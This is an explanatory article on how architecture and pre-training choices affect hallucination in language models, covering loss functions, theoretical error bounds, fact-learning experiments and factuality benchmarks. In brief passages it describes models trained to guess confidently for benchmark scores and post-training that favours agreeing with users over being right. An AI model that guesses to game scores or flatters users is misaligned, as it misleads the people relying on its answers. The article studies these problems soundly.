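# Reducing Hallucination in Language Models by Changing Architecture and Pre-training

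## Hallucination and the stages of training

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong. Researchers use the term hallucination for fluent output that is false or unsupported but reads like a true statement. Alansari and Luqman (2025) define it in almost the same terms in *Large Language Models Hallucination* and explain why fluency is part of the definition. Early language models often produced obvious nonsense, which readers caught at once, but readers can't tell from the wording of a well-written paragraph that a date in it is invented.

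Hallucination stems partly from a model's architecture and from the text and objective used in pre-training. How much developers could reduce it by changing these depends on the kind of error.

### Factual errors and contradictions of a supplied text

The word "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where it first had a positive sense, filling in plausible detail that a blurred or damaged image lacked. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded that for text it had come to mean output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source. In one of their examples, a summary gives 2021 as the year the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine, but the source article gives 2019.

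That definition suits a summariser or a translator, which always has a source to be faithful to. It fits a chatbot badly, because users can ask questions without supplying any text. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for the name of the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. The model answered Queen Urraca of Castile, but the right answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. Nothing in the conversation contradicts the model's answer, but it is a factual error, which is a hallucination that conflicts with facts about the world.

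Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, base their classification on this difference. They use "factuality" for conflicts with the world and "faithfulness" for conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own earlier steps. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same division, although Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, finds several overlapping schemes in use and no settled terminology. An answer can have one kind of error without the other. For example, a summary that repeats a mistake in the source article is factually wrong but faithful to the article.

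It is also unclear which claims should count as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues include every claim that nobody can verify, mainly to have a workable rule, and they admit that many researchers would exempt something like a proposed research idea. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal definition, in which a hallucination is any answer to a question *q* that falls outside *F(q)*, the set of acceptable answers. This is precise but too broad. Unless *F(q)* includes "I don't know", a model that declines to answer counts as hallucinating, even though it has asserted nothing false. Abstention is better treated as a separate outcome with its own drawbacks.

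Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, affects factual errors most directly, because a model picks up most of its knowledge then. These errors are also harder to check than errors in a summary, which a reader can compare with the original article. To check an answer the model gives from memory, the reader must first choose a reference to trust.

### How a model turns text into a prediction

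Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers, and all further processing is arithmetic on these vectors.

Most large language models use the Transformer, a design that computes in a stack of layers, each with two main parts: attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each position gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer multiplies a position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values. In "The Nile is long. It flows", the position of "It" can put most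 of its weight on "Nile", which carries forward information about the subject. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Huang and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat the feed-forward networks as the place where a model stores facts.

After the last layer comes the output layer. It compares the final vector with one stored vector for every entry in the vocabulary, which yields a score $z_v$ for each token $v$. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

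$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

These probabilities are all positive and add up to one, so a model with no information about Afonso's mother still spreads its full probability over possible next tokens. The software always picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The output will include an admission of ignorance only if those words are a likely continuation.

### The next-token loss

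Training begins with random values for the network's parameters, the numbers that fix what each layer does, and adjusts them to make real text more probable. The yardstick is the next-token loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $n$ tokens the total is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. Take the text "Nile flows north", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities:

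| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | Nile | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Nile | flows | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Nile flows | north | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The total loss is 4.605, or 1.535 per token. The training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. If later passes raised the probability of "north" to 0.80, the loss on that token would fall from 1.609 to 0.223.

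Now suppose that the web page had wrongly read "Nile flows south", and that the model gave "south" a probability of 0.20. The loss is again 4.605, and the next adjustment makes "south" more likely. The formula uses only the token that came next and the probability the model gave it, so it has no term for whether the sentence is true.

Across a whole corpus the same arithmetic makes the model match proportions. Huang and colleagues use the light bulb as their example of a popular misconception, since Edison improved the bulb and was not its only inventor. Say that nine in ten passages name Edison at that point and one in ten names Joseph Swan. The average loss on the name is then

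$$-0.9 \ln p(\text{Edison}) - 0.1 \ln p(\text{Swan})$$

and it reaches its minimum, 0.325, when the model gives Edison exactly 0.9 and Swan 0.1. A model that split its probability evenly would have a loss of 0.693, and one that reversed the two figures, 2.083. Better optimisation brings the model closer to what people write, misconception included. Researchers call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods.

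Pre-training still teaches a model many facts. Most of what people write about the Nile is correct, for example, and a model cannot predict it well without learning those facts. But the loss rewards a true continuation only to the extent that it is also the common one in the training text. Accurate text can also mislead a model. Huang and colleagues describe a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada. They suggest, without testing it, that this happens because the two names occur together very often. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that even pre-training on error-free data leads to some errors.

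### The order of training

Pre-training applies this loss to a corpus that, for recent models, contains trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. The models behind today's chatbots learn to predict the next token. Li and colleagues instead describe pre-training as filling in hidden words, which is how a different family of models learns. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

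Some developers then do continued pre-training, which means training an existing base model further on raw or specially prepared text, such as medical papers or documents rewritten to bring out their facts. They usually keep the same loss function. This stage is important for research on hallucination because teams that cannot afford to pre-train a model from scratch can still afford to test ideas here. However, these tests start from a model whose tendencies are already established.

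Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more probable. In the best-known version, the ratings come from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. According to Li and colleagues, base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right, but post-training often worsens calibration by encouraging detailed and definite answers.

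Two more terms recur at every stage. Retrieval means searching an outside collection of documents and adding the passages found to the model's input, so that the model doesn't have to answer from its parameters alone. A fact triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Databases store facts in this form, and developers can turn triples into training text or automatic checks.

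### How surveys sort the remedies

Surveys mostly group remedies for hallucination by cause or by stage. Huang and colleagues group them by whether the cause lies in data, training or generation. They divide the training causes into flawed architecture, an unsuitable pre-training objective and misalignment in later training.

They list two problems with architecture. A model that reads only from left to right cannot use what comes after a word, and attention can become diluted over a long text. The evidence that either problem causes factual errors is thin. They say only that one-way reading may raise the risk, and the work they cite on attention found mistakes in algorithmic reasoning, which are quite different from errors in recalling facts.

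The criticism of the training objective is that it creates a mismatch called exposure bias. The model learns to predict each token from real preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own output, so one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the answer. This is plausible, but Huang and colleagues concede that few of the proposed fixes are directly linked to hallucination, and the one they describe comes from machine translation.

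Misalignment covers faults that post-training introduces. Fine-tuning a base model on answers it lacks the knowledge to support teaches it to answer without that knowledge, and training on human preferences can favour agreeing with the user over being right. Changes to pre-training cannot prevent these errors, and the errors can undo the benefits of those changes.

Zhang and colleagues group remedies by stage, from pre-training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to generation. Alansari and Luqman use four groups: prompting, retrieval, reasoning, and a fourth that combines changes to the architecture, changes to the objective, and fine-tuning. The fourth group is little help to someone planning a training run, who may be able to change the fine-tuning data but not the network.

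Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, call a measure "mitigation" if it comes after the core pre-training stage and "prevention" if it comes before or during it. The distinction is a good one, but they apply it inconsistently. Their list of preventive measures includes fine-tuning, prompt design and methods for choosing tokens during generation, all of which come after pre-training.

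The figures Lamba and colleagues give for prevention also need care, because none of them is a hallucination rate, though they may all be real improvements. Dataset curation reduced memorisation from 1.926% to 0.189%. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs, gave 89.3% accuracy on image classification under attack. Injecting structured knowledge raised task success from 3.7% to 79.6% on tasks such as inferring short programs. Fine-tuning raised a truthfulness score from 50.18 to 64.14 on a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but it does not count as prevention under their definition.

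The labels can also hide what a team would have to do. Huang and colleagues classify two proposals as changes to the training objective: adding a topic prefix to each sentence of a factual document, and placing related documents next to each other. As they describe them, both change the text and leave the loss formula alone. Sorting the options by what must change is more practical. Changing the text, or how much each token counts in the loss, is the least disruptive because the network and the software that runs it can stay the same. A training target for "I don't know", training on text in both directions and a reward for accuracy are more disruptive because they alter what the model learns to do. Changes to attention or the output layer, an added lookup memory and a built-in connection to an outside source alter the network itself or how it runs. The sections below follow this order, with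 fact-checking in post-training last because it acts on whatever the earlier choices produced. Before considering any of these options, a planner needs to know which errors pre-training can remove and how to tell whether a change has removed them.

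## Which errors pre-training can and cannot remove

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that even accurate training text leads to some errors. The proof compares writing valid text with judging whether a text is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that reliably writes valid text must in effect rule out the invalid alternatives. A base model will therefore generate false statements where its training text offers no way to tell them from true ones, and the proof gives a minimum rate for these errors. The proof does not depend on the Transformer or on next-token prediction.

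### From writing text to judging it

The argument considers only plausible strings and leaves out gibberish, which current models rarely produce. Some of the strings are valid and the rest are errors. Call the two sets $V$ and $E$. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains valid strings only. The base model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

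$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$$

The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test strings are samples from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can serve as the judge: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise label it an error. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test strings that this judge labels wrongly. Then

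$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The derivation is short. Let $A$ be the set of strings above the threshold. The judge makes a mistake when a valid string lies outside $A$ or an error lies inside it, and each half of the test has half the weight, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

Every error in $A$ has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the last term is at most the probability that the model gives to those errors. Let $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$, the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to $A$. The other term is then at most $\hat{p}(\text{not } A) + \delta$. Part of $\hat{p}(\text{not } A)$ falls on errors, and the rest falls on valid strings. There are at most $|V|$ of these valid strings, each with a model probability of at most $1/|E|$, so their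 total probability is at most $|V|/|E|$. The sum of the two terms is therefore at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$, which is the bound.

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For prompted models, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. With true-or-false questions it equals one and the bound is useless, so the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice. The prompted version also assumes that the training text consists of valid dialogues with the same mix of prompts that users send, which is not true of any web corpus. The paper argues that a mismatch should lead to more errors, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

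### Facts without a pattern

Birthdays are the standard example of a fact that a model cannot infer from anything else about a person. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of 2025, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

The paper models such facts as random. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and each training example contains either the right date or "I don't know". For a person who never appears in the training text, no method can do better than guess. The error rate therefore depends on how often such people come up, which the singleton rate estimates. It is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number $N$ of training examples. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and those of two local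 councillors once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four people have their birthday given only once.

The model doesn't necessarily get the councillors wrong. They matter because of an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of items that appear once in a large sample is close to the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, then about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people who are missing from the training data. With a probability of at least 99%,

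$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. Take a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million examples. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is 0.015, which leaves an error rate of at least 0.18 for a model with $\delta = 0$. The paper also gives an efficient method that reaches about 0.20 with perfect calibration, so the bound is nearly tight. With one million examples the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.08, and with 10,000 it disappears. The rule of thumb that 20% singletons mean 20% errors therefore needs a great deal of data behind it.

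Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved a similar bound for models without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training documents are accurate and that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts. Their main assumption is regularity, which in its simplest form means that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Their example is posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the ones it generates. Regularity fails if many people eat the same lunch every day, and a model can then make fewer errors by learning their habits.

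More text does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that with many heavy-tailed distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows. Few scholarly references should appear only once, however, because authors, universities and search indexes all repeat them, so there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent them. Nor is there a statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala conclude that different architectures and learning algorithms might reduce errors in references and arithmetic, but their bound for arbitrary facts does not depend on architecture.

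### Calibration and abstention

Both bounds have a term for miscalibration. In the 2025 version this term is $\delta$, which compares the model with the training distribution at a single threshold. Keeping $\delta$ small is a weak requirement, and pre-training tends to meet it. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum, assuming the network is flexible enough to make that change. OpenAI found that its GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning.

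This term can lower the bound to zero for a model that abstains. If a model gives the right date for everyone in the training text and says "I don't know" about everyone else, it makes no errors. All its answers lie above the threshold, so $\hat{p}(A) = 1$. But if people who write about birthdays always give a date, the model's answers match only 80% of what they write, so $p(A) = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. This cancels the singleton rate of 0.20, and the bound drops to zero. However, the next-token loss discourages abstaining, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on "I don't know" gets a very large loss each time a new obituary gives a date.

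The theorem thus applies to calibrated base models and does not show that every language system must hallucinate. The paper's counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The counterexample holds if abstention doesn't count as an error, but it offers developers little reassurance because the program is useful only for questions that someone anticipated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame the errors that remain after post-training on tests that reward guessing, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*.

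Giving up calibration does not by itself help prevent hallucination, according to Das and Srivastava (2026) in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a calibrated model that faces many missing facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. The converse also holds, since a model that only repeats accurate training statements cannot hallucinate. One of the earlier bounds weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on corpus size without adding an assumption.

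This result covers facts like birthdays but has little bearing on a model that works out something new and correct. In the framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The proof also assumes regularity, which makes all new statements equally likely to be true and so rules out drawing conclusions from known facts. To prevent hallucinated birthdays, a developer has to make the model repeat what the text supports or abstain, and other kinds of miscalibration won't help.

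### Repeating some examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appear. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

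One experiment deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some of their training examples. In models trained on 5,000 records, repeating 312 of them, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some settings. The proposed explanation is that repetition moves probability towards records the model has learned well and away from statements it is unsure about, where rare facts and falsehoods look alike.

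To test larger models, researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, two older Transformer families, on 10,000 invented biographies. With a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained the small T5 normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, whereas continued ordinary training would have slowly improved it. In GPT-2 the effect of timing was reversed, with repetition at the end increasing hallucination and repetition at the start reducing it by 8–10%. Today's chatbots mostly share GPT-2's left-to-right design, so the 8–10% reduction is more relevant to them.

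The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from fine-tuning small models on artificial text, not from pre-training. It is also not fully independent of the theory, because the journal lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match Kalai's and Vempala's initials and affiliations. The measure is the share of freely generated statements that are false, so a model can improve its score in an unhelpful way by repeating a few familiar facts. Miao and Kearns warn that their models might favour the repeated examples in this way.

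### What labelled falsehoods make possible

That risk is one side of a more general trade-off between avoiding errors and covering everything that is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies this trade-off in a setting where the true statements form an unknown set and the learner knows only a list of candidate sets. The learner receives more and more true examples, and it succeeds if its output eventually includes all the remaining true statements (breadth) and nothing false (consistency).

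Suppose the true set is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and a learner sees only true examples. After any finite number of examples, some numbers have not appeared. If the learner always treats the smallest unseen number as false, it will be wrong again and again when the set is complete, but if it treats every unseen number as true, it will be wrong forever when one number is excluded. If the learner also sees labelled false examples, it can assume the set is complete until a number arrives labelled "false", and from then on it will be right.

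Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most interesting lists of candidates, no learner in a broad class can achieve both breadth and consistency from true examples alone. The class includes every model that generates one token at a time, so changing the network would not help. If the learner also receives examples labelled as false, it can achieve both for any countable list. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency without breadth is always possible from true examples, which fits a model that makes few errors because it makes few kinds of statement.

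*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a parallel result for detection. A detector trained only on true statements typically cannot succeed, but one also trained on labelled false statements can, again for any countable list. The difficulty remains even if some errors are allowed. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every hallucination rate, there is some list of candidates for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one.

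Ordinary pre-training text contains many false statements but no labels identifying them. The theorems therefore support giving a model some signal about what is false. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest getting this signal from feedback in post-training, though the mathematics does not require it to come at that stage. The results describe what happens with unlimited data, so they do not establish how many false examples a developer should collect. The detection paper also does not determine how much mistakes in the labels would matter.

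### Errors that a better model can avoid

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also covers errors made by models too weak for their task. Its simplest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only the words "out of". The probability of "her mind" is therefore the same after both prompts, as is the probability of "his mind", so if the prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. Adding data doesn't help, but a network that can use earlier words solves the problem.

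Letter counting is a less clear case. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials, partly because the model receives tokens such as "EEP" rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. R1 has the same network as V3, so extra training and longer reasoning were enough to fix the error.

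The paper lists further causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | What could reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern in the facts | Birthday of a person absent from the training text | Abstention or an outside source |
| Model too weak for the task | Trigram model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" | A stronger architecture, or sometimes longer reasoning |
| False training text | Common misconceptions | Better text or post-training |
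| Computationally hard question | Decrypting a message without the key | Abstention |
| Unfamiliar kind of prompt | Whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier | Training text with more varied questions |

A new architecture is the direct remedy in only one row of the table. It might also help with facts that the model fails to recall even though they are in the training text. The theory of singletons does not cover these facts.

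### Facts that are in the training text

To measure such failures, researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on fact triples from Google's database of facts. The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from about 6.5 million triples to more than 550 million. Each triple appeared once per pass through the data. To test a model, they gave it a subject and relation and counted its answer as a hallucination if the completed triple was not in the dataset.

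The largest model, trained longest on the smallest dataset, still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had trained on. Reaching that level took more than 20 passes through the data and a model roughly ten times larger than standard scaling rules recommend for that amount of text. On subjects held out of training, every model hallucinated at least 50% of the time. More passes reduced hallucination on the training facts but eventually increased it on the held-out subjects. For a model of fixed size, a larger dataset led to more hallucination because there were more facts to learn.

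The 5% figure depends on how the software picks tokens. When it always picked the most probable token, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model also gave fewer of the right answers to the many questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper. Hron and colleagues caution that their triples lack the repetition of ordinary text, where the same fact appears in many wordings. A model probably doesn't need 20 passes over web text to learn well-known facts, but it may for rare ones.

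Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation for errors that persist even when the training data are complete and correct. They treat a model as a store of limited size that must report how confident it is that a statement is one of the $n$ facts it learned. When facts are rare among plausible statements, the memory this takes is about

$$n \cdot \text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) \text{ bits}$$

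where $\mu_K$ and $\mu_N$ are the distributions of confidence scores for facts and non-facts, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. For a store that accepts every fact and also wrongly accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of non-facts, this comes to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. Wrongly accepting 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and 0.1% takes 10. Each halving costs another bit, and no fixed budget per fact reaches zero.

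Guo and Li prove that under the logarithmic loss, the best strategy for a model with limited memory is to be equally confident about all the facts and some falsehoods, rather than to forget some facts or be unsure of everything. Small Transformers trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger pre-trained models fine-tuned on real book numbers. This makes it harder to avoid errors by abstaining, since a model with limited memory cannot perfectly identify which facts it has learned. A stricter threshold for answering reduces false answers but also rejects more true ones. More memory for these facts, or an outside source, reduces both kinds of error. The theory is idealised and applies only to facts that a model cannot infer from others.

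### When the errors appear during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model learns facts over the course of training. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, and trained a Transformer with 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on biographies built from sentence templates. They tested it on each person with templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not answer by repeating a memorised sentence.

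The model learned in three phases. It first learned the overall distribution of each attribute, such as how common each birthplace is. Its performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people. It began to connect individuals with their attributes only after this period. During the flat period, the attention layers were learning to carry information from a person's name to the point where the model needs it. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat period disappeared. They saw the same three phases in a recurrent network, which reads text without attention, so switching between the two designs does not avoid the delay.

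Mentioning some people more often than others shortened the flat period but then slowed learning about the people mentioned least. Training on a small group first and then on everyone combined the advantages and left the model with more knowledge at the end.

When the model began to recall facts about people in its training text, it also began to hallucinate, giving overconfident answers about people who were not in it. A calibrated model would spread its probability over all the plausible birthplaces of an unfamiliar person, but this one favoured particular wrong answers. The singleton bound doesn't require this overconfidence, so a change in training might reduce it. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had trained on, and training for abstention could use that difference.

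When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on people missing from its pre-training data, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies restored some of this recall but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small feed-forward network with no attention reproduced the effect, which suggests that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers.

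## How to measure whether a training change reduced hallucination

A change to pre-training can teach a model more facts and also cause it to make more false statements. To detect this, an evaluator has to report right answers, errors and abstentions separately, because a model can cut its error rate to zero by never answering and can raise its accuracy by guessing instead of abstaining.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

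| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 55 |
| Errors | 40 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 30 |
| Right answers as a share of attempts | 60% | 79% |
| Right answers minus errors | 20 | 40 |

Model A's accuracy is five points higher than Model B's, but A also makes 25 more false statements. If each error loses one point, B scores 40 and A scores 20. B scores higher whenever the penalty per error is more than a fifth of a point, because A's five extra right answers come with 25 extra errors.

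OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

### Choosing the penalty for an error

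How much an error should cost depends on how sure a model ought to be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state this as a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

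points. This is zero when $q = t$ and positive when $q$ is larger, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. The scores of the two models then depend on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty per error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −80 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The table keeps each model's answers fixed. A model that followed the instructions would abstain more as the threshold rose, and evaluators can check whether a model does this by running the same questions at several thresholds. If the test doesn't state a threshold, the ranking depends partly on which model's level of caution happens to suit the penalty.

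Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to a threshold of zero, where guessing can only help. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that developers who optimise for such scores will produce models that guess, and that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh these benchmarks.

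This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result, and it mainly concerns post-training. But a team that chooses its pre-training method by accuracy alone will also miss an increase in errors. Some rankings have started to account for errors. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that version 5.0 of this general model ranking gives a 10% weight to accuracy on a hallucination benchmark and 5% to avoiding errors on it.

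### Testing a base model

Many tests are designed for assistants that follow instructions, but a base model only continues text. One solution is to show it solved examples. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gave most of its base models 15 questions and answers in the form "Q: … A:", followed by a new question. Because the model continues the pattern, it will rarely if ever abstain unless some of the examples do, and its error rate will be roughly 100% minus its accuracy.

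Evaluators can also supply several possible answers and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. This avoids grading free text, but it shows only which of the supplied answers is most probable, and the model might have generated a different answer if none had been supplied.

Neither method shows whether a base model's uncertainty could support abstention. To test that, an evaluator can ask each question many times. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked assistants each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. In every model, more frequent answers were more often right, and for o1-preview, the best calibrated, frequency roughly matched accuracy. The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. Repeated sampling should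 also work for base models, because it doesn't depend on following instructions. The evaluator can count low-frequency answers as abstentions and compare two base models at the same number of attempted questions.

### PopQA and TriviaQA

PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tests facts about both well-known and obscure subjects. Its 14,000 questions are built from templates and fact triples in Wikidata, a public database, and cover 16 relation types, such as director or occupation. PopQA measures popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, so researchers can report results for rare facts separately. An overall average can hide these results. Larger models did better overall, but on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%.

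Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in a particular training corpus. The answers for some relations are also easy to guess. A model can guess a person's nationality from their name, and "red" is a good guess for any question about colour. A gain on PopQA is therefore more convincing if it appears in relations like author and director, where guessing is harder.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* to test reading comprehension. It contains 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, with about six supporting documents per question. Researchers now often leave out the documents to test a model's factual recall. TriviaQA is too easy to distinguish between the best current models, but it can still be useful for the much smaller models in many pre-training experiments.

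TriviaQA's standard test set overlaps with its training set, which matters if a study trains on the training questions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), citing *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), reports that 71.7% of test answers also occur as training answers and 33.6% of test questions have a counterpart in the training set. None of these counterparts is an exact duplicate, so a search for identical text would miss them.

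Both tests usually rely on string matching. PopQA counts an answer as right if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer, so a response that lists several candidates can pass. TriviaQA accepts any listed alias of the right answer, as *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) describes, but no list covers every wording. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared exact matching with human judgement and found that matching severely underestimated accuracy, mostly because of differences in phrasing. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that matching also changed the ranking of models. A training change that only makes answers shorter or more standard in form could look like a gain in knowledge.

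### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA contains only questions with one short, stable answer, to avoid disputes over grading. Annotators at OpenAI wrote its 4,326 questions, keeping only those for which at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. A judge model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the judge on only two, but they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty.

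Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed questions whose sources conflicted and near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. The judge originally rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. It now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

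The main score is still an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. If a model attempts $m$ of $n$ questions and gets $c$ right, its score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

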